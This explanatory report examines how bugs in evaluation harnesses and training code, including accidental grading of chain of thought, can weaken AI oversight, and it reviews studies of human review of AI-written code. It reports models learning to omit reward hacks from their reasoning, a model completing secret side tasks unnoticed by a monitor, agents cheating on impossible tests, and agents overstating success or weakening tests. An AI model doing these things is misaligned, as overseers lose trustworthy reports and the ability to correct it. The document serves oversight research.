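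Infrastructure problems can also remove tasks from a test. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified when it evaluated two of its models. The missing 23 tasks are 4.6% of the test, enough to decide a result near a threshold if the model would have solved nearly all or nearly none of them.

Test settings can also raise a score unfairly. Cursor, a maker of coding tools, found that in 63% of Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro, the model had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the projects' file histories and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%, which makes it less likely that the company designed the test to embarrass a competitor.

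These cases show that small faults and settings can move a score across a threshold. None of them shows that a coding assistant introduced the fault, and people made many such mistakes before assistants existed. Assistants change how much of the code people write themselves, and perhaps how much of it they read.

### How much of their code AI writes

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Merged code is code accepted into the shared collection from which the company builds its software. The share had been in the low single digits before Claude Code appeared in February 2025. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report put the share for its production codebases at a "large majority", according to Benzinga (2026).

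EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* reports that Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that 75% of the company's new code was generated by AI and approved by engineers, up from 50% the previous autumn. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because one counts merged code and the other counts new code, and each company decides for itself what counts as written by AI.

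An earlier dispute shows how much the definition matters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was true of a minority of teams and that, on average, AI wrote closer to 50% of merged lines across the company.

None of these figures is specific to oversight code. A share of merged code also leaves out scripts that people run once and delete, which they often use to analyze test results quickly. Anthropic's disclosure about Opus 4.6 is therefore better evidence that AI works on evaluation software than any company-wide percentage.

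The volume of code may matter more than the share. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, and in August it still did not believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. But a reviewer still has to read the extra code, even if it adds little to productivity. Someone who used to read all of a colleague's code in an hour a day would now need eight hours at the same pace. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up.

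Anthropic's response is to have Claude read every proposed change before it is merged. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. That is a good result, given that Anthropic's engineers had already missed these bugs, but most of them would still have got through. The studies of AI-assisted programming provide more evidence on how well people review such code.

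### The charge of circular evaluation

Critics quickly noticed section 1.2.4.4. The essay *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* criticizes Anthropic for acknowledging the circularity of its evaluation without resolving it, but credits the company with more openness than any other leading developer. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz complains that most of the system card consists of Claude evaluating Claude, with little or no human supervision. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who singled out the model's work on its own evaluation infrastructure.

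The charge combines two worries, deliberate tampering and shared blind spots. Tampering would require a model that has hidden aims and can pursue them unnoticed through ordinary debugging, and there is no evidence that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything. A shared blind spot requires only that a model repeat a mistake, as the assistant could have done in the tests for the CV monitor. A model that misunderstands a task could likewise write a grader that marks its own wrong answer as correct.

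Outside testing is the most direct answer, because an organisation that uses its own test harness avoids the bugs in the developer's. The UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research and Andon Labs all tested Opus 4.6, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation spent a week testing it for dangerous biological knowledge. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, used its own measurements of the model when it reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage risk.

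Anthropic still ran most of the evaluations of Opus 4.8 itself, and Mowshowitz objects that outside testers get only days. They also can't repeat every test. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that some headline results depend on internal test software or on settings that the public can't use. Simula adds that this is common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google about how it compares models.

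Developers can also use a model to check the evaluation. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic tried having Claude compare several models' results across the research-automation tests. This analysis revealed grading failures, submission format problems and other gaps. Anthropic judged that these did not affect its overall conclusions because it had run many trials and was not relying on the automated tests to rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The analysis also showed Opus 4.6 breaking the rules of one task, a problem that people had found by hand in the previous model.

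So the method works on at least some real faults. It is still partly open to the objection that it is circular, because the checker was another Claude model and may miss the same faults as the model it checked. A model from a different developer would be more independent, but developers may be reluctant to show their most sensitive tests to a competitor's model.

Anthropic also had several layers of human review. A separate internal team criticised the capability report before the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made their decision. But these people were reviewing a report, which would not have shown the timeout bug. They would have seen a score of 49% and perhaps a remark that the result was close.

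Someone could have found the bug without reading any code. The harness in the example recorded 102 failures, of which 12 were actually successes. A person who picked 20 of the 102 at random and read the records of what the model did would have about a 94% chance of picking at least one of the 12, and a correct solution marked as a failure is fairly easy to recognise. This check takes perhaps a day, however much code the assistant wrote.

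Another check is to run a known correct solution to each task through the harness, which should pass them all. This would expose a grader that expects the wrong database language, but it might not expose the timeout bug, because a prepared solution can finish in seconds while a model takes an hour to find one.

The users of public benchmarks are one more safeguard. Many of Terminal-Bench's repairs began with user reports, and the Chinese developer Z.AI contributed to 11 of the 28 repairs. Developers keep many of their tests for dangerous abilities private, with good reason, because publication could help people misuse them or let models learn the answers. But far fewer people can then notice when a correct answer has been marked wrong.

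## Training code that graded models' reasoning by mistake

In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each disclosed that training code had graded a model's chain of thought. All three try to avoid this because a model graded on its reasoning may stop writing down the things a monitor looks for.

### Why developers leave the reasoning ungraded

Reinforcement learning trains a model with rewards, and each scored attempt is an episode. Models sometimes find ways to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper, reports that as the company trained its agents for longer, the agents found more complex hacks that were harder to detect.

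Reasoning models often write down a plan to cheat before they carry it out. Suppose a developer is training a model to fix bugs, and the reward code gives it credit if the program passes its tests. The model can't find the bug, writes that it will delete the failing test instead, and does so. A monitor that reads the reasoning can flag this at once, while one that sees only the edited files has to work out why a test is missing. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes reading the reasoning as potentially far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

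Suppose the reward code also subtracts half a point whenever the reasoning mentions deleting a test. The model can avoid the penalty by fixing the bug, or by deleting the test without mentioning it. When the bug is hard to fix, deleting the test is easier and still earns the full point. After enough training, the model may cheat as often as before without the monitor flagging anything.

OpenAI reported, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique*, that directly optimising a model's reasoning may improve performance for a while but does not remove all misbehaviour and can lead the model to hide its intent. It advised against applying strong pressure of this kind to the most capable reasoning models. In December 2025, Anthropic amended its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 to make clear that it was still refraining from training on the chain of thought.

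Training doesn't always cause this damage, and *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether reinforcement learning makes reasoning less useful to monitors. The reasoning is also an incomplete record to begin with. In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the risks from Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic expresses little confidence that any leading model gives a full and accurate picture of how it reasons. It makes the weaker claim that when a model needs many steps in sequence to solve a problem, it gets little benefit from steps it leaves out of the text. A monitor therefore has a fair chance of seeing a long and complicated plan, but a model could decide to do slightly worse on a test without writing much.

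### What the reward code could see

Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that a technical error had given reward code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. In some cases the reasoning went to a preference model, a model that scores responses by how good people would find them. The same error had affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

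Before training, Anthropic checked its training environments, the packages of tasks and reward code that a model practises on, for possible reward hacks and for mismatches between the instructions and the reward. It fixed numerous problems. An environment that mistakenly gives the model's reasoning to the reward code can pass both checks, because its task can still make sense and its reward can still match the instructions.

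Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points to an earlier, separate error that Anthropic had already reported for Opus 4.6. It affected fewer than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. An older model, Claude Opus 4, also had its reasoning exposed to grading, but apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this. Anthropic reported another error after the April disclosure. According to Benzinga, it estimated in its August 2026 risk report that reasoning had leaked into the reward calculation in at least 2.7% of episodes for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

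At OpenAI, language models read a transcript of each attempt and scored it. In part of the training of several GPT-5 models, those transcripts included the chain of thought. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that this happened in 1.5% of episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found the problem by building an automatic detector for this kind of grading and running it on past training runs. Anthropic described its own error without explaining how staff had found it.

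*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google later analysed it to estimate the effect of grading the reasoning, and cited the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

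### What changed in the models

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has the clearest measurements of the three. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

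A rough calculation shows how misleading the reasoning had become. If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, 100 hacks at the start would correspond to 126 at the end. The model would have mentioned about 89 of the first 100 and about 80 of the later 126. Someone who counted only the mentioned hacks would see a fall of about 10%, even though the total had risen by 26% and the number of unmentioned hacks had grown from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted hacking-related words would think hacking had fallen by more than half.

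In a comparable Google run, the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning its hacks at a roughly constant rate. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the model in the other run to stop mentioning them. But it is still one small run, and the penalty targeted the same behaviour that the model stopped mentioning. The graders at Anthropic and OpenAI could see the reasoning, but neither company has said its graders were told to penalise anything in it, so I expect a weaker effect there.

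OpenAI looked for such an effect and found no clear sign of one. It first checked whether seeing the reasoning changed the graders' scores, and any difference was too small to measure easily. It then tracked a monitorability score, which measures how much a monitor can learn about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and this stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of the widely used Thinking version. In separate experiments, it graded reasoning on purpose, and the properties it examined did not change substantially. All but one of those experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident had in any released model.

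Anthropic was less sure about its own models, saying that the grading error plausibly had some effect on Mythos Preview's reasoning but that the size of the effect was unknown. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When Mythos Preview wrote long chains of thought, it succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with roughly zero for earlier models. Anthropic considers this a modest but notable gain in the model's control over what its reasoning contains. The grading error is a doubtful explanation, though, because Opus 4.6 was trained with the same error and did not show the gain. Mythos Preview is also much more capable than Opus 4.6, which could explain the difference.

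Other tests were more reassuring. On a second set of secret side tasks, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than its predecessor, depending on the setting. When Anthropic replaced the model's reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, the model solved them just as well. This suggests that it was not hiding information in its choice of words, though the test can't detect thoughts that the model never wrote down.

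### How small an effect could escape notice

Redwood Research, which studies the risks of misaligned AI, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimated that OpenAI's evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern is about effects too rare for either of OpenAI's measurements to detect.

The review describes a hypothetical case in which the model's reasoning mentions wanting power for itself in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowers the score only in those episodes. Since the grader handled 1.5% of all episodes, this would happen in 0.0015% of them, or 15 in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which appears to be an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to leave out that one subject while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and the monitorability score would not change.

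Fifteen episodes in a million may still be enough to teach a model something, because a leading developer's training runs are so large. Redwood thinks even a tiny fraction of one could exceed the training in almost all published research on the subject. The corrected figure makes that comparison less certain, and outsiders can't check it because OpenAI keeps the scale of its training secret.

Redwood's reviewer thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the grading had suppressed mentions of power-seeking or something similarly worrying. Even if it had, the model's reasoning would probably still reveal any attempt to do something damaging. The bigger problem would be that researchers might never learn that the model had such aims.

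The review's conclusion also depends on trusting OpenAI. The company showed Redwood a draft and added answers to Redwood's most important questions, but it asserted some things without publishing the evidence. Redwood wrote that the post would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

### Whether a simple audit would have found the errors

Redwood criticized Anthropic more strongly. Its earlier review argued that after the first error in Opus 4.6, Anthropic should have changed its process at least enough to keep reasoning from reaching the reward code again. If a developer can't be confident that training went as planned, its safety assessments lose much of their value. The same review praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of the grading. OpenAI had not yet disclosed its own error, and even well-informed outsiders had been unable to detect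 it.

Redwood said its guess was that many teams at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel and that nobody was responsible for checking all of them for this mistake. It proposed that someone read 100 random samples of exactly what the reward code receives to check that the chain of thought is not included.

If 8% of the inputs contain reasoning, each sample has a 92% chance of being clean. The chance that all 100 are clean is 0.92 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 0.02%. The audit would almost certainly have found the larger error. For the earlier one, at 0.01%, the chance of missing it is 0.9999 to the power of 100, or about 99%. The same formula gives the results for the other disclosed rates:

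| Share of inputs containing reasoning | Case | Chance that 100 samples miss it | Samples needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | Mythos Preview | 0.02% | 36 |
| 2.7% | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lower bound | 6% | 110 |
| 1.5% | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 22% | 199 |
| 0.1% | Upper limit of Anthropic's new target | 90% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | Earlier Opus 4.6 error, upper bound | 99% | About 30,000 |

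The calculation assumes that the samples are independent and that the reader recognises the reasoning every time. The samples would not be independent if the auditor drew ten from each of ten environments, because a fault in reward code tends to affect every episode in its environment. The auditor would learn little more from ten samples in one environment than from a single sample. The audit would then be equivalent to about ten independent samples, and its chance of missing an 8% error would rise to 43%.

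Sampling is more likely to catch an error if reviewers know which part of training to check. If the smaller error had been entirely within the last 1% of training, up to 1% of the inputs there would have been faulty, and 100 samples from that part would have had up to a 63% chance of catching it. Redwood Research suggested paying special attention to the end of training because it may have more influence on the finished model.

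Redwood also proposed an automated test. A program changes only the reasoning in a finished episode and runs the reward code again. If the score changes, the reward code must be using the reasoning. Language-model graders' scores vary a little from run to run, so the program has to look for changes larger than that. Unlike the 100-sample audit, this test could run on a great many episodes in every environment. Redwood estimated that noticing the error in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken someone a few hours, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of weeks.

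Anthropic had already accepted part of the criticism. It judged that the errors it had found in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security did not pose significant risks with a model of this ability, but that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. Redwood acknowledged that Anthropic's safety case did not rely much on readable reasoning, and did not consider the incidents typical of how carefully the company works. Benzinga reports that by August Anthropic was introducing controls meant to bring the leaks below 0.1% of episodes. As the table shows, a 100-sample audit would usually be too small to confirm that the rate had fallen that far.

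### How later models could inherit the effect

Correcting the reward code only partly protects the next model, because developers reuse data from earlier models. Anthropic began Mythos Preview's training by having it imitate transcripts from previous Claude models, including their reasoning. Those models had learned in a similar way from older ones, some of which had been under some pressure to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. If an earlier model had learned to leave certain thoughts out of its reasoning, a new model trained on its transcripts would start by learning to do the same.

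Filtering the transcripts could make this worse. Suppose an old model cheated in 1,000 transcripts and, like Google's model at the end of its run, did not admit it in 364 of them. A filter that removes every transcript with an admission of cheating would delete the other 636 and keep the 364. The new model would then see cheating only in transcripts with no admission of it. Anthropic disclosed that filters with access to the reasoning had screened some of Mythos Preview's imitation data, but not what the filters were meant to remove.

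Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* cites experiments in which goals and values passed from one model to another through reasoning text even after researchers had tried to filter them out. Redwood worries about the same effect at OpenAI, which also trains some models on the output of earlier ones. It is unknown how much the accidental grading has affected later models this way.

Accidental grading may not be the largest influence on what models write in their reasoning. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes small experiments in which researchers penalised models for mentioning a form of cheating in their final answers. The models stopped mentioning it in their reasoning as well, although nobody had graded the reasoning. One of Redwood's researchers guesses that Anthropic's models write out less of their thinking than OpenAI's do, and that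 this kind of spillover explains more of the difference than accidental grading does. A developer could therefore avoid grading reasoning by mistake and still end up with a model whose reasoning omits what a monitor needs.

### Whether AI wrote the faulty code

None of the three developers is known to have said that AI-written code caused its error. Anthropic called its error technical, and the available accounts of the OpenAI and Google cases don't identify who or what wrote the code. Coding assistants do a lot of the programming at these companies, so one may have been involved, but people also make mistakes like passing an extra field to a function. The incidents are good evidence that a small fault in a training pipeline can weaken the oversight of a powerful model, but not that coding assistants cause such faults.

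Redwood Research predicts that faults like these will become more likely as developers hand more of the work to AI. It argues that current models mainly try to do well in ways that someone might check, and reasoning exposed to the reward code is easy to overlook because the training run still finishes and the scores still go up. But AI assistants could also help catch these faults. They can easily write a program that tests for the problem by altering the reasoning and rerunning the reward code. At Anthropic, such a test could have prevented the fault in three models.

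The threat model in Anthropic's April risk report covers harmful actions that go against the model's intended values and explicitly excludes honest mistakes. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* criticises the August report for keeping that exclusion, and argues that recent failures at OpenAI did mostly incidental harm, including to a training pipeline.

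## What studies of AI-assisted programming found

None of the three developers has said whether a person or an AI wrote its faulty training code. Researchers know more about AI-written code in ordinary software, where they can count changes, plant defects and rerun tests. Their studies show how closely people read an assistant's code and whether tests catch the defects those people miss. These findings matter for oversight code because a fault there can do damage only if it gets past the same readers and tests.

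In 2022, before coding agents, Neil Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Assistants at that time mostly suggested short pieces of code, whereas agents now write whole changes and their users often see little more than the result.

### More code and less human review

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling engineers' output with AI within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change to the shared code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. Active developers opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month each in early 2025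 and 44.3 by April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with colleagues' output in the same months. By their main estimate, AI use accounts for an increase of about 1.5 times. The rest of the doubling happened for all developers at the same time, so the researchers could not tell how much of it was due to AI.

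The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, and the share approved without any comment stayed at around half.

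These shares understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 a year later. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were doing more careful reviewing than before. But the number that nobody reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. If oversight code at an AI developer followed the same pattern, the best-reviewed parts might be better than before while the unreviewed part grew ninefold.

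When people did review an AI-written change, however, they wrote about 9% more comments on it than on a comparable change by the same author, and took about 20% longer to finish. So when reviewers approve AI-written code with little scrutiny, the reason seems to be that they have too much of it, rather than that AI wrote it.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied a much larger group, more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work on their own, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases. The researchers attribute the smaller rise in releases to the later steps that people still have to do, such as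 reviewing changes and preparing a release.

The same bottleneck partly protects users, because much of the extra code never reaches them. Oversight code may lack that protection. An evaluation harness has no customers and often no formal release, so an engineer can run it the same day an assistant writes it. The GitHub study doesn't cover software that companies use only internally, so it can't be used to determine whether oversight code lacks this protection.

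### What a steady revert rate can hide

A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because the change broke something. If AI-written code were much worse than human code, you would expect more reverts. He and colleagues found that the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company and did not rise when a developer began using AI. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging an AI-written change.

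Results are similar in public code, but they vary between agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), a census of 180 million code repositories, found that developers reverted commits by Anthropic's Claude Code 32% less often than human commits, and commits by another agent, OpenHands, 34% more often. For all three agents in this part of the census, AI commits were the last change to a file before a bug fix less often than chance would predict.

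This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, which is all that He and colleagues claim. They warn that reverts miss many defects and that the company may have applied its AI label mainly to safer changes. The number of bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with a 1.8-fold rise in all pull requests under the same model. The researchers could not tell whether the extra fixes repaired old code or new AI-written code.

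A more basic problem is that engineers can revert a faulty change only if someone notices the fault, so the revert rate depends on both the number of faults and the share that engineers notice. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 changes are faulty and engineers notice half of those. They revert 20 changes, or 2%. A year later, 80 of 1,000 changes are faulty, but engineers have less time to look and notice only a quarter. They again revert 20 changes, so the revert rate is still 2%, but the number of faulty changes left in the code has risen from 20 to 60.

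Revert rate is an even worse measure for oversight code, because the faults people notice are mostly the less dangerous ones. If a change makes a monitor raise hundreds of false alerts, the person who receives them will want it reverted quickly, but if a change makes the monitor skip a tenth of all sessions, no alert reveals the problem. Over time, the unnoticed faults stay in the code, so a low revert rate could mean either that the code is good or that the monitor is missing things without anyone noticing.

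### How well people check an agent's work

An experiment can avoid this problem by planting defects and counting how many people find them. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three, and a coding agent to write the code. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had an obvious defect that failed the supplied checks in another, and had a silent defect that passed them in the third. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

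In one task, the program had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not have revealed the error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have seen that the balance was not zero.

Nearly everyone did some checking of their own on the tasks with silent defects, but far fewer got as far as fixing the defect:

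| Stage | First round (36 tasks) | Second round (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the supplied checks | 92% | 91% |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed the defect, by any route | 28% | 51% |

The largest drop is between the first two rows. Participants reran an example that already worked, or asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. A few then produced output that showed the defect but did not realise what it meant. Participants learned how their first three programs had done before starting the second round, where they checked no more often but chose better things to check. Practice may explain part of the improvement.

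Participants' confidence gave almost no warning that they had missed the silent defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the program met all the requirements at four or five out of five. The time they spent was a better indicator, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. Skill in Python also helped, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

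The tasks were short and the stakes low, and only seven of the participants were advanced programmers. The defects also varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75% depending on the task. Engineers who maintain an evaluation harness know their code much better than these participants knew theirs, and would probably do better. But even the advanced programmers missed more than 40% of the silent defects, in programs that were each a single function.

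A second experiment concerns assertions, the lines in a test that state what must be true of a program's result. A test fails if one of its assertions doesn't hold. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, showed 86 Python programmers short functions with AI-written assertions and asked whether each assertion was right. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what they would have got by guessing. They were equally confident in both cases.

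Suppose an assistant writes 100 assertions for a harness and 20 of them are wrong. Reviewers with those accuracy rates would accept about 59 of the 80 correct assertions and about 10 of the 20 wrong ones. About 15% of the accepted assertions would then be wrong, down from 20% before the review, but the reviewers would also have rejected about 21 correct ones.

Having the AI explain its assertions did not help overall. Poor explanations lowered accuracy compared with good ones, and they made programmers more confident than no explanation did. The assertions came from two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A current assistant would probably get fewer wrong, but people may not be better at spotting the wrong ones that remain.

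The third study, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), is about habits rather than accuracy. It is based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Besides reading finished code, the developers set limits before the agent started, planned the work with it and watched it as it ran. But they found agent-written code hard to review, and one shortcut they took was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) draws on the same interviews and describes another shortcut, assuming that the agent would follow its plan exactly.

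Seventeen interviews can't show how common these shortcuts are. The shortcuts are reasonable for a busy person if the tests are good. But if the same assistant wrote both the code and the tests, the developer is relying on it to check its own work.

### Tests that record a fault as correct

Suppose an AI developer's policy says that a person must read every session with a risk score of 80 or more. An engineer asks a coding assistant for a function that picks out those sessions, and the assistant writes this:

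```python
def needs_review(score):
    return score > 80
```

The function is wrong for a score of exactly 80, because it uses "more than" where the policy says "80 or more". The engineer then asks for tests. The assistant reads the function, works out what it does and writes:

```python
def test_needs_review():
    assert needs_review(95) == True
    assert needs_review(80) == False
    assert needs_review(20) == False
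```

All three assertions pass, but the second one records the fault as the correct behaviour. If the scores come in steps of ten, every session with a score of 80 goes unread. The engineer would have been better off without that assertion, because if a colleague later corrects the function, the test will fail and the correction will look like the error.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, measured how often models write tests that treat a bug as correct behavior. They took 318 Java methods with real bugs from public projects, each in a faulty and a corrected version, and had 11 models write tests from each version. They called a test misguided if it passed on the faulty version and failed on the corrected one. When given the faulty code, the models wrote significantly more misguided tests, and significantly fewer tests that found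 the bug, than when given the corrected code. Since the two versions had the same purpose, the difference must come from the fault.

One of the methods, "equals", compares two pieces of text. The faulty version treated identical texts as different if the program had stored them in different ways. A model that read this code wrote a test requiring the wrong answer, although the method's name strongly suggested the right one.

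The researchers also had the model describe what the method was meant to do, then write tests from that description without seeing the code. This produced fewer misguided tests and found more bugs. Giving the model both the description and the faulty code helped much less. When the code had no bug, testing from the description alone caused about as many false alarms as before, so an engineer could use it without knowing whether there was a bug to find.

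But a description written from the code can recover an intention only if the code contains some sign of it, such as a method named "equals". Nothing in the `needs_review` function shows whether a score of 80 should count, because that rule exists only in the policy. To get a useful test, an engineer would have to think of giving the assistant the policy and withholding the function, though doing so takes only a minute.

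The models in this experiment, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, date from 2025, and newer ones may be harder to mislead. The underlying difficulty would remain when an assistant has misunderstood the task. In *Position*, a paper arguing for coding agents that are easier to supervise, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that developers rarely write tests before asking an AI for code. The AI usually writes both together, so the tests are not independent evidence that the code is correct.

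Tests can miss more faults when the assistant that wrote the code also writes the tests. Suppose 10 out of 100 functions are faulty and independent tests catch 80% of the faults, leaving two. Now suppose the assistant writes the tests, and five of the ten faults come from a misunderstanding that it repeats in the tests. The tests miss those five and catch four of the other five, leaving six. Once the engineer has fixed everything that failed, every test passes in both cases, so the two test reports look the same.

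### Agents that pass tests without doing the task

The assistant in the last example made an honest mistake, but agents also sometimes pass tests in ways their instructions forbid. *ImpossibleBench* measures this with coding tasks whose tests contradict the written instructions, so no correct program can pass. The instructions tell the agent to stop and point out any flawed test rather than work around it, so every pass counts as cheating.

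On tasks from real software projects, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated in 76% of cases in the first version of the benchmark and 54% in the second. On short, self-contained problems, it cheated in only 2.9% of cases in the first version. Stricter instructions cut its cheating rate on the short problems from 92% to 1% in the second version, but a similar change on the real projects cut it only from 66% to 54%. Hiding the tests from the agent nearly eliminated cheating but made the agent worse at the ordinary tasks. Letting it read the tests but not change them preserved its performance and prevented some of the cheating.

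GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the newer results are mixed. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) found that the rate of confirmed rule-breaking among successful attempts on five sets of agent tasks generally rose with successive model releases, then fell with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The fall was sharpest on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark on which Cursor had found many copied fixes. Test settings differed between models, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers mathematical research and office work as well as coding, still finds that leading models often cheat when a task becomes difficult.

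These benchmarks put agents under unusual pressure, so the 76% rate doesn't estimate how likely an assistant is to cheat on an ordinary request. But work on oversight code can involve a milder version of that pressure, such as when an engineer asks an agent to "get the harness tests passing before the release tonight".

An agent can also report more success than it has had. Mitchell and colleagues list reports that conceal failures as one reason agents are hard to oversee. Serious cases appear uncommon in real use. A language model that reviewed records of about 8,600 coding sessions flagged severe overstatement in about 2% of them, such as an agent reporting that a review had passed before the review had finished. Agents seriously weakened a test or review without permission about as often, though nearly half of those cases came from one user, whose projects had detailed review rules that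 an agent could break.

At that rate, a team that runs 500 sessions a week would receive about ten seriously misleading reports. For most software this is a nuisance, because the feature doesn't work and somebody complains. A false report that an agent has tested a monitor could go unnoticed for much longer.

### Faults that AI finds and people miss

AI also catches faults that people have missed. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) took 29 real bugs from public Python projects and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write a test for each. The AI-written tests detected 20 of the bugs (69%), while the projects' existing human-written tests detected five (17%).

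The researchers acknowledge that the comparison favours the AI. Gemini had a description of the bug and the code that fixed it, whereas the people had written their tests before the bug was known or without it in mind. The researchers say that Gemini's advantage disappears without this information. So the experiment shows that a model is good at turning a known bug into a test, which is a narrower skill than finding an unknown one.

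Writing a test for a known fault is still a useful skill for oversight code. The engineers who found that the CORE-Bench grader was rejecting 96.12 could have asked an assistant for a test requiring the grader to accept it. The test would then fail if a later change to the grader brought the fault back. People tend to skip this work because it is dull, but an assistant can do it in a minute.

Coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during the tests, is a popular measure of test quality, but it can mislead. In the same experiment, it was 85% for the human-written tests and 88% for the AI-written ones, too close to be a reliable difference, although one set caught four times as many bugs. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026), however, reports a strong correlation between coverage and effectiveness when models write tests from correct code.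 Coverage is still not a safe guide when the code may be faulty. For example, the three assertions for `needs_review` run every line of the function and pass despite its mistake.

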